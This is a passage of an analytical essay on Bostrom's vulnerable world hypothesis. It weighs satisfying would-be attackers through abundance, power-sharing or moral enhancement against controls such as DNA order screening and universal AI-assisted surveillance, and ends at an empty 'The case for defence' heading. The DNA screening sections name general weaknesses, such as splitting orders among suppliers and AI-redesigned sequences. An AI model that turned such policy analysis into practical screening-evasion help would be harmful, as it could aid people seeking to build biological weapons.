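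Under the formula, taking 90 per cent instead of 50 per cent is worth an extra 0.26 units whether or not total wealth has grown, so abundance gives the greedy party more to lose but doesn't make greed any less rewarding. Drexler accepts this implication but thinks the formula misdescribes people. Someone on $100,000 a year would be far more eager to reach $200,000 than to turn a windfall of $100 million into $200 million. This seems right for most people, and it strengthens his argument.

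In an earlier talk from 2018, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler said that growth on this scale could end poverty while leaving everyone's rank unchanged. In his example, billionaires would build starships and the poorest people would have orbital spacecraft. He wanted negotiators to draft agreements before the growth arrived, so that governments would have a plan when their old assumptions collapsed.

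MacAskill and Moorhouse are more doubtful about how wealth changes what people want. They accept that the very rich will spend most of their money on the wants that are slowest to wear off. Those wants might be altruistic, but someone might equally want to collect galaxies, build more and more shrines to himself or own larger works of art than his rival. Billionaires are a discouraging example. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

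According to Forethought, people whose ordinary wants are still unmet might be satisfied by a bargain that meets them. Once they are very rich, each further unit of wealth may matter to them as much as the last, and they become much harder to satisfy. This is a reason to agree on shares early. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that some people's ideals would cost very little to fulfil in a rich enough world, and think society should fulfil those ideals.

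Abundance would probably work well on extortionists, because they want money and would have less reason to risk their lives for it. It would also help some people whose grievances come from poverty. It would do much less to satisfy someone seeking revenge, and nothing to satisfy someone who wants to blow up a city out of curiosity. It may also arrive too late, because mass destruction could become easy before the world becomes a thousand times richer.

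### Sharing power

People also fight because they have no say in how they are governed. Until fairly recently, many scholars of civil war thought that ethnic grievances were too common to explain rebellions, which are rare. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) argued that these scholars had measured grievance poorly. Counting a country's ethnic groups, for example, doesn't show which of them hold power.

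So they asked nearly 100 experts to record which ethnic groups had a share of central government in 155 countries in each year from 1946 to 2005. They then counted the armed conflicts that began between the government and rebels fighting in a group's name, including only those that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. They found 146 in 29,519 "group-years" (one group observed for one year).

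| Group's position | Chance that a conflict began in a given year |
|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy only | 0.24% |
| Powerless | 0.60% |
| Discriminated against | 0.93% |
| Separatist autonomy | 3.99% |

Overall, a conflict began in 0.66 per cent of the years in which a group was excluded from central power and 0.23 per cent of the years in which it was included. The rate for included groups rises to 0.33 per cent, half the rate for excluded ones, if we leave out groups that ruled alone or nearly alone, which by definition could not rebel. But after allowing for differences in group size, national income and past conflict, Cederman and colleagues estimated that excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel.

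Groups that had lost power within the previous two years were at even greater risk, being 5.3 times as likely to become involved in a conflict. Groups that had fought before were 2.4 times as likely. A government that includes a group and later excludes it may therefore do more harm than one that never included it. It is also better to include a group before its first war than after it.

Groups with regional autonomy had no share of central government, only some control over their own province or district, but conflict was as rare among them as among groups that governed the country. This suggests that people can be satisfied without very large concessions.

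Including everyone has its own dangers. In a companion study, Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that violent infighting becomes more likely when many competing elites share power. We also can't be sure that exclusion causes all of the extra rebellion, since some governments may exclude a group because they already expect it to rebel.

Even if the whole effect is real and inclusion would shrink the apocalyptic residual by the same factor of three, this would remove only 8 to 16 per cent of the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, according to the earlier table. A threefold reduction is a huge success in preventing civil wars, but it isn't nearly enough when a single willing person could use a technology to cause mass destruction.

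### From groups to individuals

Inclusion probably would not shrink the residual by close to a factor of three, because a group can be at peace while some of its members are not. In the data, ten of the conflicts involving groups that already shared power were attempts to secede. Radical splinter organizations that disliked the deal their group had accepted made most of these attempts, including the United Liberation Front of Assam in India and Albanian rebels in Macedonia. Cederman and colleagues observe that parties and their representatives take part in government, not whole ethnic groups. A cabinet seat may therefore satisfy the politician who holds it without satisfying every member of the group.

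Rebels need recruits, money and places to hide, which is probably why larger excluded groups were more likely to rebel than smaller ones. Inclusion can stop a rebellion by persuading most potential supporters not to help, even if the angriest few are just as angry. With easy nukes, the angriest few wouldn't need supporters. The study would also count a group as peaceful if one of its members murdered 20 people for political reasons, since that isn't a conflict between an organized rebel force and the army.

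The finding about lost power may apply better to individuals. Cederman and colleagues took the idea from theories of individual emotion, which hold that people are especially likely to feel angry when they lose power or prestige and blame someone else. They proposed that groups react similarly. If the theories are right, a society that wanted fewer dangerous individuals should be careful about how it sacks, expels and humiliates people, especially those who know how to make a pathogen. This inference is plausible, but we can't use data on civil wars to estimate how many individual attacks such care would prevent.

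Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who also writes on the philosophy of science, thinks policy should concentrate on the experiences that lead people to join the residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects to treating the residual as a fixed list of people, and he thinks totalitarianism accounts for a significant fraction of it. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth.

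Ćirković therefore recommends opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged. He suspects that people who turned against the world out of hatred for a cruel regime may be easier to win back, since their hatred began with a moral objection. He accepts that this would not reduce the residual to zero, but thinks it would give us more time. He also warns that a government that watches everyone might create more people who want to destroy it.

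The suggestion is sensible but has very little evidence behind it. A novel can illustrate how a person might come to want the end of the world, but it isn't evidence of how many people do. Even in this novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire whose hatred of humanity comes from radical environmentalism. Of the real people and groups discussed so far, Aum Shinrikyo and Kaczynski both came from democracies. Defeating totalitarianism would be good for many other reasons, but we don't know how much it would shrink the residual.

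### Changing what people want

If society can't give people what they want, perhaps it could change their wants. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued for "moral enhancement", the use of drugs or genetic methods to make people more altruistic and more concerned with justice. They worry that cognitive enhancement, such as a drug that made people cleverer, would help a morally corrupt minority cause a catastrophe. Gordon and Ragonese write in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that Persson and Savulescu conclude moral enhancement is urgent and should come first.

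Unlike money or power, moral enhancement might work on people whom no concession could satisfy. A nihilist who became kinder would not need anything in return for leaving society alone.

However, nobody knows how to do it. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2012 that no one had found a treatment with precise enough effects, partly because the field was so new and small, and that perhaps no one ever would. The Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, adds that a drug meant to strengthen someone's sense of justice might just make him short-tempered. This side effect would be serious here, since many people who kill for revenge already think they are doing justice.

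The post also raises the problem of getting morally corrupt people to take the drug. Suppose it worked perfectly and 99 per cent of the world took it. If refusal were unrelated to character, the residual would shrink by 99 per cent. But people who want to destroy the world are the least likely to volunteer for a treatment that would stop them wanting to. In the worst case, the 1 per cent who refused would include the entire residual, so the drug would make other people nicer without reducing the number who want to destroy the world.

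A government could make treatment compulsory, but then it would have to find and treat people determined to avoid it. That would be controlling them rather than satisfying them, and it would require much of the same policing as stopping their attacks.

The bioethicist John Harris raised another objection, that putting moral enhancement first would hold back cognitive progress that saves lives. Gordon and Ragonese argue that it would also delay moral enhancement itself, which Persson and Savulescu say we urgently need. That delay seems plausible, since designing a drug that improves people's characters without damaging them would presumably take very clever researchers.

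Bostrom finds it hard to imagine anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide that would greatly reduce the threat by changing people's motives.

### Incompatible demands

Some wants conflict however rich or generous a society is. The mildest case is status. Even if everyone became a thousand times richer, only a tenth of people could be in the richest tenth. Drexler thinks abundance would help somewhat, because people can keep their places in the ranking while everyone lives well. That suits people who are afraid of losing their place, but not people at the bottom who want to be at the top, because they can get there only if others move down.

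Contradictory demands are a worse problem, but there are fewer of them than it might seem. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a pleasant, conventional future while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Two groups can sometimes also share a place. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could build a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

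People who want almost the same thing can be harder to reconcile than people who want different things. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's and Bob's values seem more alike, but either of them could probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with the other, because no act of worship can honour both gods.

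Separate territories would let Annie and Bob each worship as they liked. This works for demands about how someone will live, such as a wish to follow a strict religious law among people who share it. It fails when the demand is about how everybody else lives. If Annie can't bear anyone worshipping Bob's god, even in another galaxy, separation won't satisfy her. Much of the ideological hatred on Bostrom's list of motives is likely to involve demands about other people.

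The desire to rule others is the hardest to satisfy. Drexler, who is generally optimistic, admits that it remains a problem even with vast resources. Two people can both be rich, but they can't each rule the other. If mass destruction is easy, giving a would-be tyrant subjects would make society less safe, because those subjects could also cause mass destruction and would now have a grievance.

Nobody knows how many people have demands like these and would kill if they didn't get their way. But a general offer that satisfied 99.99 per cent of the world would still leave 800,000 people unsatisfied. If one in 100 of them were willing to use a weapon of mass destruction, that would be 8,000 people, the same number as in Bostrom's guess.

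## Preventing nearly every attempt

If thousands of people still wanted to cause mass destruction after society had offered them everything it could, society would have to stop them. It could keep them from getting the means, or watch for attempts and break them up in time. The mildest controls affect only people who handle a few unusual materials, while the most extreme would mean watching everyone all day. How strict the controls must be depends largely on how common the weapon's ingredients are.

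### Guarding a rare ingredient

Nuclear weapons are the easiest case, because very few people have any use for plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. These states let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material to check that none has gone missing. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb.

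This control barely burdens ordinary people, but it works only while the material remains hard to make. Bostrom therefore wants to discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could let someone enrich uranium in a smaller plant with less energy. The research might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but he doubts that this benefit would outweigh the harm of making a bomb easier to build.

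### Screening DNA orders

Synthetic DNA is harder to guard because biologists need it for everyday research. A scientist sends a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. Before making it, many companies compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and look into the customer, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. They then fill, delay or refuse the order.

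Screening DNA orders began in the United States as a voluntary practice, which *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces to government guidance from 2010. The health department's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR) describes a later framework that restricted where scientists with federal life-sciences funding could buy DNA. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework.

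The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of the genetic code), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorized. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, so at the end of 2026 screening still depends heavily on companies choosing to do it.

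The policy's obvious gap is that it doesn't apply to buyers without federal funding, which a terrorist is unlikely to seek. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, includes other criticisms. Kevin Esvelt of MIT says that someone could divide an order among several companies in pieces too short to trigger a check. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins says that many older benchtop machines are already in use, and that DNA can be altered without making it from scratch.

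Gene synthesis companies that screen orders also lose business to those that don't. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an industry executive, asks Congress to make screening compulsory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking for the same thing, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill that would have the Secretary of Commerce require every gene synthesis provider to screen its orders and customers.

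Even successful screening of DNA orders would leave a lot of room for attackers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those caught a dangerous order, a company chosen at random would stop it 72 per cent of the time. Someone who tried three companies would have a 63 per cent chance of getting the DNA from at least one. But he would risk a visit from the police each time a company refused, and another target is to stop him from finding out which companies are lax.

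Stopping 72 per cent of attempts reduces attacks by a factor of less than four, but the earlier example of a million holders, one of them undeterrable, required a factor of 200. However, an attacker needs more than DNA, and few people can turn it into a weapon. Screening is most useful while few people can do this, because it helps keep the number of holders small.

### Checking staff and restricting knowledge

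Since the anthrax letters of 2001, American institutions have had to assess employees who handle dangerous pathogens, and federal agencies vet those employees too. Bostrom criticizes this system because other countries have different rules, which lets a would-be attacker look for a job where nobody checks carefully. He adds that the rules focus on samples of pathogens, although the danger comes increasingly from information and technology.

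He suggests licensing amateur biologists and restricting DNA synthesis machines to a few closely monitored companies, which would sell DNA as a service. This would be inconvenient for some scientists, but much less intrusive than watching the whole population.

Governments have also tried to control knowledge. Under the "born secret" rule in American law, information about how to design or make nuclear weapons is secret, wherever it comes from, until the government declassifies it. A 1951 law lets defence agencies keep an invention secret when someone applies to patent it, but an inventor can avoid this by not applying. In the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite the government's legal challenge.

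Scientists have rarely tried to censor themselves, and when some considered holding back research on bird flu, the debate drew more attention to the results. Bostrom notes that successful censorship might leave no public record, so the known cases may make it look less effective than it is. Still, he thinks censorship can only delay the spread of dangerous knowledge, because other people can rediscover what is suppressed. Restrictions on what AI models will explain can likewise only delay it.

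### When the ingredients are everywhere

Each of these controls relies on a bottleneck that an attacker has to pass through, such as an airport gate for a hijacker, but easy nukes have no bottleneck. Bostrom says that restricting materials fails when too much of the economy needs them, or when they are already widespread by the time somebody discovers that they can be used for mass destruction.

Even if 99.9 per cent of the world's people handed in their batteries, eight million would not. As with moral enhancement, the people who refused would probably include most of the dangerous ones.

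An ingredient can become common gradually. Making DNA once required a specialist company, but a laboratory can now do it with a benchtop machine. If such machines became as ordinary as printers, authorities would have no list of companies to regulate and would have to watch how people used them.

Bostrom says that whether surveillance works depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the authorities can distinguish them from innocent behaviour. If a monitoring system had a 1 per cent chance each day of noticing a plot, it would catch 97 per cent of plots that took a year but only 1 per cent of those that took an afternoon. Preparations involving glass, metal and a battery might also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary repair, such as mending a lamp.

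### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a system that might work even then, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any of the inmates. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects.

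If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the video to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send the police or a drone. Wearers can take off their tags only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities unless an investigation needs them. Other software and staff watch the officers for signs of abuse.

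The names are deliberately Orwellian. Bostrom says the details are only illustrative, and that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against such systems.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. With 8 billion people and world output of about $112 trillion, it would now cost $1.12 trillion, or 1 per cent of output. He thinks the system might save money, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and governments could spend less on police, courts and prisons.

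At $140 a year, the system can spend about 2.4 cents on each hour a person is awake. AI has brought part of the work close to that price. In 2019, software could recognize many objects in a video but could explain much less about what people were doing with them. By 2025, commercial AI models could answer questions about long videos, and the cheapest cost about 10 cents per million tokens, the small units into which they divide text and images. Using such a model to examine one image per second for 16 hours a day, at 70 tokens per image, would cost about $147 per person per year.

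That is slightly more than the whole budget, and it leaves out sound, the tag itself, data transmission and staff. But the estimate uses retail prices, and the software could save money by analyzing closely only when something changed. The cost of machine interpretation no longer seems like a decisive obstacle.

Human review could be more expensive, depending on how often the software raises an alert. If everyone set off one alert a month and each took an officer five minutes, the system would need about 4.4 million officers. At one alert per person per day, it would need 135 million, and paying them the world's average income of $14,000 would cost $1.9 trillion, well over the entire budget. Bostrom mentions that each suspicious video could instead be sent to 100 random citizens, and passed to the authorities if at least ten think it needs investigating. At one alert per person per month,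 everyone would spend about eight hours a month watching other people's videos.

It is much harder to know whether AI has become accurate enough. Developers can test a model on thousands of videos of people cooking, but they have hardly any videos of people preparing to cause mass destruction. They can therefore measure how often the model raises a false alarm, but not how many real plotters it would miss.

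AI may be making DNA screening less accurate. Most screening programs look for sequences that resemble known pathogens and toxins. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but keeps its dangerous function. It can also help someone split a dangerous design into parts that each seem harmless. People who wanted to avoid detection by a freedom tag could presumably also ask an AI system for advice.

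### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

Even a very accurate test will flag mostly innocent people if plotters are rare enough. Bostrom's guess of one person in a million gives 8,000 plotters worldwide. A test that wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the other 8 billion people will flag 8 million of them. So even if it catches every plotter, it flags about 1,000 innocent people for each one.

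Bostrom thinks that if easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The test in this example would lock up a thousand. To bring that down to a hundred, it could wrongly flag no more than 0.01 per cent of innocent people, which would still send 800,000 of them to prison.

He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who appears to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. That is nearly the same standard, because 99 of every 100 people with a 1 per cent chance would be innocent. Someone flagged by the 0.1 per cent test has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter.

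The ratio is worse if the test looks for actual preparations, because at the earlier rate of one attack per person every 50 years, only about 160 of the 8,000 will attack in a given year. A test that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people over the year would flag 50,000 of them for each attacker. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent per day, it would raise 8 million false alarms every day.

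But an alarm doesn't have to lead to prison. In the Panopticon, an officer first watches the video and may just ask the wearer what he is doing. If officers cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people and none of the plotters, 80,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion, or ten for each plotter.

But an officer would see about a thousand harmless videos for each dangerous one, and people who rarely find anything tend to become careless. If officers wrongly cleared one plotter in ten, 800 would remain free. If each of them attacked once every 50 years, they would destroy 16 cities a year. If a single attack were a catastrophe, as with a pathogen, keeping the risk to 1 per cent per century would require a system that missed only about one attack in 1.6 million.

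Officers who are afraid of missing a plotter will act on weaker evidence, so more innocent people will go to prison. After the first city has been destroyed, officers would probably rather imprison innocent people than miss another plotter.

False positives do less harm when the people flagged face milder consequences. If all 10,000 laboratory workers in the earlier example took the 0.1 per cent test, it would flag about ten innocent people. That is still about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter, because there is only a 1 per cent chance that the group includes one, but the ten would lose access to a laboratory rather than their freedom. Bostrom suggests similar half-measures for the wider population, such as barring suspects from buying dangerous equipment, or making only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear a tag. Monitoring a list of 8 million people would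 cost about $1.1 billion a year, a thousandth of the full price, but it would be useless against anyone who had never attracted attention.

### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the argument in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He admires Bostrom but questions the danger and the remedy.

Hanson has never seen a data series for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes which shows that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage, though people in technology often say they are. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of weapon lethality and found no strong trend in how much damage small groups can do. The index rises very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large teams to support them.

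This is good evidence that the danger has not been growing steadily, and it fits what Clauset and colleagues found about terrorist attacks. But Hanson recognizes that Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't require a steady trend. If nuclear bombs had turned out to need only glass, metal and a battery, nobody could have foreseen the danger from a graph drawn in 1932.

A society that sees no trend toward easy mass destruction might reasonably wait before building anything like the Panopticon. Bostrom answers that by the time a sign appears, it might be too late. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anyone might use it to kill millions. Universal surveillance would take years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

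Hanson's second worry is that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules designed around extreme cases tend to be bad. People can imagine an unlikely disaster caused by too much government as easily as one caused by too little. Suppose universal surveillance reduced the chance of devastation this century by five percentage points and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by five points. Whether to build it would depend on which outcome was worse, and nobody can estimate either probability well. Hanson also thinks that governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggests studying the response to fears about nanotechnology as an example.

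Hanson also objects that Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger government because he considers them well known. If stronger government has benefits that nobody has noticed yet, it may have unnoticed downsides too. Hanson would rather make governments better at using power before giving them more of it. That seems sensible whether or not the danger is real, but it would do little good if an easily made weapon of mass destruction appeared first.

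### Despots and dissent

A system that can stop any attempt to destroy a city can also stop any attempt to organize a strike. Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as mass murder. But a surveillance tag that records a man assembling a bomb would also record him reading a banned newspaper, and a new government could change what counts as suspicious overnight.

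Despots have so far had to worry about revolt. Universal surveillance would let them arrest the organizers almost as soon as they began to organize. Ordinary people, like those who wanted to blow up cities, would lose what Schelling called the power to hurt, so the government would have less reason to offer them anything. A bad regime would also be hard to remove, so it could last much longer than any in history.

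Dissent could disappear even without a despot. Bostrom worries that an intolerant majority could impose its views on everybody, and that people who feel they are always being recorded will become bland and conventional. Many now widely accepted opinions began with a few people who met in private, sometimes illegally. If everyone had been wearing a tag, those people might never have risked meeting.

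Bostrom's proposed safeguard is "structured transparency". The system would operate only if several independent bodies gave permission, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. If five bodies held keys and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all five were corrupt would be 1 in 100,000. But a despot would try to appoint the heads of all five, and the probability would then be much higher.

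Requiring more permissions also makes the system slower. If each body independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing to approve a genuine emergency in time, five of them would block timely action in 23 per cent of emergencies. That is far too high when someone needs only an afternoon to build a bomb. Letting the police act first and get permission afterwards would solve this problem but remove much of the protection.

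Leaving the system switched off until an emergency creates a similar danger. Bostrom quotes Sanchez's (2013) warning that cameras the police could use only with a warrant might work properly for years and then come under the control of people who abuse them. By then the cameras would be hard to remove.

Bostrom replies that refusing to build a careful system may not prevent a careless one. If a city is destroyed first, frightened governments may hastily build a system without safeguards. He also thinks that some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting for protection against easy mass destruction. The first reply is plausible if people can predict that a weapon that is easy to make is coming. If it never comes, building the careful system will have created a risk of tyranny without any benefit.

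### Every state has to take part

Universal surveillance in one country does little good if somebody can release a pathogen in the country next door. Suppose a country of 8 million people refuses to take part. If one person in a million would cause mass destruction, eight of them live there. If each attacks once every 50 years, that makes 0.16 attacks a year. If each attack is a catastrophe, that is 1,600 times the target rate, even if every other country stops every attempt. Plotters from elsewhere would also have reason to move there.

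Bostrom says such a state would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates or terrorists, even if it refused only because its constitution protected privacy. Other governments would have good reason to complain, and probably to take action.

The same problem already affects DNA screening. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 per cent, so customers who failed an American check could try to order from abroad. Border checks would not reliably stop the parcels. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents lack standard procedures for identifying biological material, and that past interceptions have depended more on luck than on planning.

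Control therefore still requires bargaining, but among about 200 governments rather than with billions of people. This is a big improvement, because governments are easy to find and can offer each other money, trade and protection. In a country with an average income of $700, for example, the Panopticon would cost a fifth of national output, but richer countries could easily cover that cost.

Unanimity would still be hard to achieve. If each of 200 governments had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that they all agreed would be only 13 per cent. As in Miettinen and Vanberg's model, a government that knows its consent is essential can hold out for better terms. It can also withdraw after agreeing. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, even though that treaty requires much less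 of a country than continuous surveillance of everyone in it would.

Strong surveillance might also make governments more dangerous to each other. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens. A government that could see everything its people did would be better at all three. It could also exempt its weapons scientists from wearing tags, and other governments would want inspectors to check that it hadn't.

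Economic pressure may work better than a treaty for narrower controls. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts on DNA screening in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins argues that if the United States made screening a condition of selling there, foreign companies might adopt it even if their own governments didn't require it. ChinaTalk also calls for putting screening on the agenda for talks between the United States and China, since it costs both countries little and neither has a strong reason to oppose it.

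These methods would do much less to spread universal surveillance. A company may screen its orders to keep its American customers, but a government that regards continuous surveillance as tyranny won't accept it to get a trade deal. Bostrom says that, in theory, one dominant superpower could impose the system on everyone else in an emergency. That would avoid the need for 200 agreements, but people in other countries would have to hope that the superpower stayed benevolent.

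## Comparing the two responses, and defence as a third

A society that has satisfied most people can also stop most of the attempts by the rest and limit the damage from the attacks it fails to stop. Premise (4), that safety requires either satisfying nearly everyone or preventing nearly every attempt, leaves out this combination. We can estimate the combined effect of these measures by multiplying their individual effects.

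### One formula for every response

The expected number of catastrophes per year is **N × P × U × M × D**, where:

- N is the number of holders
- P is the chance that each would attempt a catastrophe in a given year if society did nothing
- U is the share of would-be attackers whom society leaves unsatisfied
- M is the share of attempts that the authorities fail to stop
- D is the chance that an attempt they fail to stop becomes a catastrophe despite society's defences

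Suppose there are a million holders, each with a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a catastrophe in a given year. If society does nothing, U, M and D all equal 1, and the expected number of catastrophes is one a year.

| Response | Catastrophes expected per century | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | almost 100% |
| Satisfy 99% of would-be attackers | 1 | 63% |
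| Stop 99% of attempts | 1 | 63% |
| Do both | 0.01 | 1% |

Together, the two responses reduce the danger by a factor of 10,000, which meets the target of 1 per cent per century. Neither comes close alone. If defence helped too, each of the three would have to cut the danger by only about 95.4 per cent to achieve the same result.

Each response also does more good when the others are already in place. Halving the expected number of catastrophes from 100 a century to 50 leaves a catastrophe almost certain, but halving it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of one from 63 per cent to 39 per cent. Bostrom's low estimate of the benefit from halving the apocalyptic residual is for a world without effective preventive policing, and halving the residual could achieve more in a world that had it.

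However, satisfying 99 per cent may be impossible. In the earlier example, the one undeterrable person among a million holders made 0.02 attempts a year. That is 2 per cent of the one attempt a year assumed here, so even a perfect offer would prevent only 98 per cent of attempts. Control and defence would have to reduce the remaining danger by a factor of 200. Control could do this alone by stopping 99.5 per cent of attempts. Alternatively, control could stop 90 per cent and defence could keep 95 per cent of the others from becoming catastrophes.

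### When the effects don't multiply

The 1 per cent figure holds only if the people who remain unsatisfied are as easy to stop as everyone else, but an offer may leave the people who are hardest to catch. Suppose that ordinary attackers would make 99 of the 100 attempts expected in a century, and the police miss one in 200 of those. A careful loner would make the other attempt, and the police have an even chance of stopping him. Overall, they stop about 99 per cent of attempts. If society then satisfies all the ordinary attackers, only the loner is left, and the chance of a catastrophe in a century is about 39 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

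An offer might also have the opposite effect. It could win over skilled people with careers and families, leaving attackers who are too disorganized to hide what they are doing.

Control can also create new attackers. Ćirković warned of this, and Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, blames compulsory social distancing and vaccination during the Covid pandemic for a political backlash that he thinks may last for decades. Neither estimates how many people might turn violent, but the formula gives the increase in attempts that would make control useless. A system that stops half of all attempts does no good if it doubles their number, while one that misses only one in 100 still reduces the danger unless it makes attempts 100 times more common. Controls are therefore most likely to backfire when many people resent them and attackers can easily evade them.

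On the other hand, people who feel that society treats them well may accept controls they would otherwise resist, and may be more willing to report a plot. Bostrom thinks that if many people became slightly more benevolent, this might prevent few attacks directly but make society cooperative enough to support stronger policing and global governance.

The amount of resentment depends partly on how the control works. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", although he means very strong safeguards more than literal proof. He is surprised by how little Apple seems to harm individuals, given that it knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen.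 This is only mildly reassuring, because an organization that has to stop bombers needs the power to arrest people, which Apple lacks. But Nielsen observes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so there may be easy improvements that nobody has tried.

Very strong control could also weaken a government's reasons for satisfying people. Bostrom imagines an AI police force that can suppress any resistance, and robots that can replace human workers. A ruler would then no longer need people's consent or labour. Bostrom takes some comfort in automation letting a ruler give everyone a high standard of living for a smaller share of national income, but the ruler would still have to want to do so.

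### Cost, speed and mistakes

Satisfying people by paying everyone $1,000 a year would cost about seven times as much as universal surveillance. But the people who receive the money can spend it, whereas surveillance uses up equipment and labour that could have made something else. Society as a whole loses only the cost of collecting and distributing the payments, plus whatever output the higher taxes discourage. Narrow controls such as DNA screening cost far less than either.

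They are also the quickest response where a bottleneck exists. American airlines all began searching every passenger on the same day, but universal surveillance would take many years to build, and ending poverty would probably take decades. Agreements between governments can be just as slow, and Bostrom points out that one country may change its mind while another is still deciding. He adds that the time available could be negative, if people can plausibly deny the danger until after protection needed to be in place.

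Both responses are hard to reverse. Officials who have gained power from a surveillance system may refuse to give it up. A government can cancel a benefit more easily, but the people who lose it may be angrier than if they had never had it. Ethnic groups that have recently lost power are likewise more prone to conflict. A society that wants to satisfy people should therefore avoid promising more than it can keep providing.

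In the formula, satisfying half of the attackers is as good as stopping half of the attempts, but in practice an attacker whose attempt fails may try again. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, someone who keeps trying has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. Control therefore works much better when the police stop the attack and also catch the attacker. They usually caught hijackers but rarely catch ransomware attackers.

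The responses differ most if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A society that had reduced poverty and shared power would have happier citizens and probably fewer civil wars. One that had built universal surveillance might have less ordinary crime, but would have taken on a risk of tyranny for little reason. This favours starting with satisfaction and narrow controls, and demanding much stronger evidence before building anything like the Panopticon. But that evidence may come too late. Bostrom also thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as better protection for whistleblowers, but warns that they would cover only some dangers and might work only for a while.

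### The case for defence

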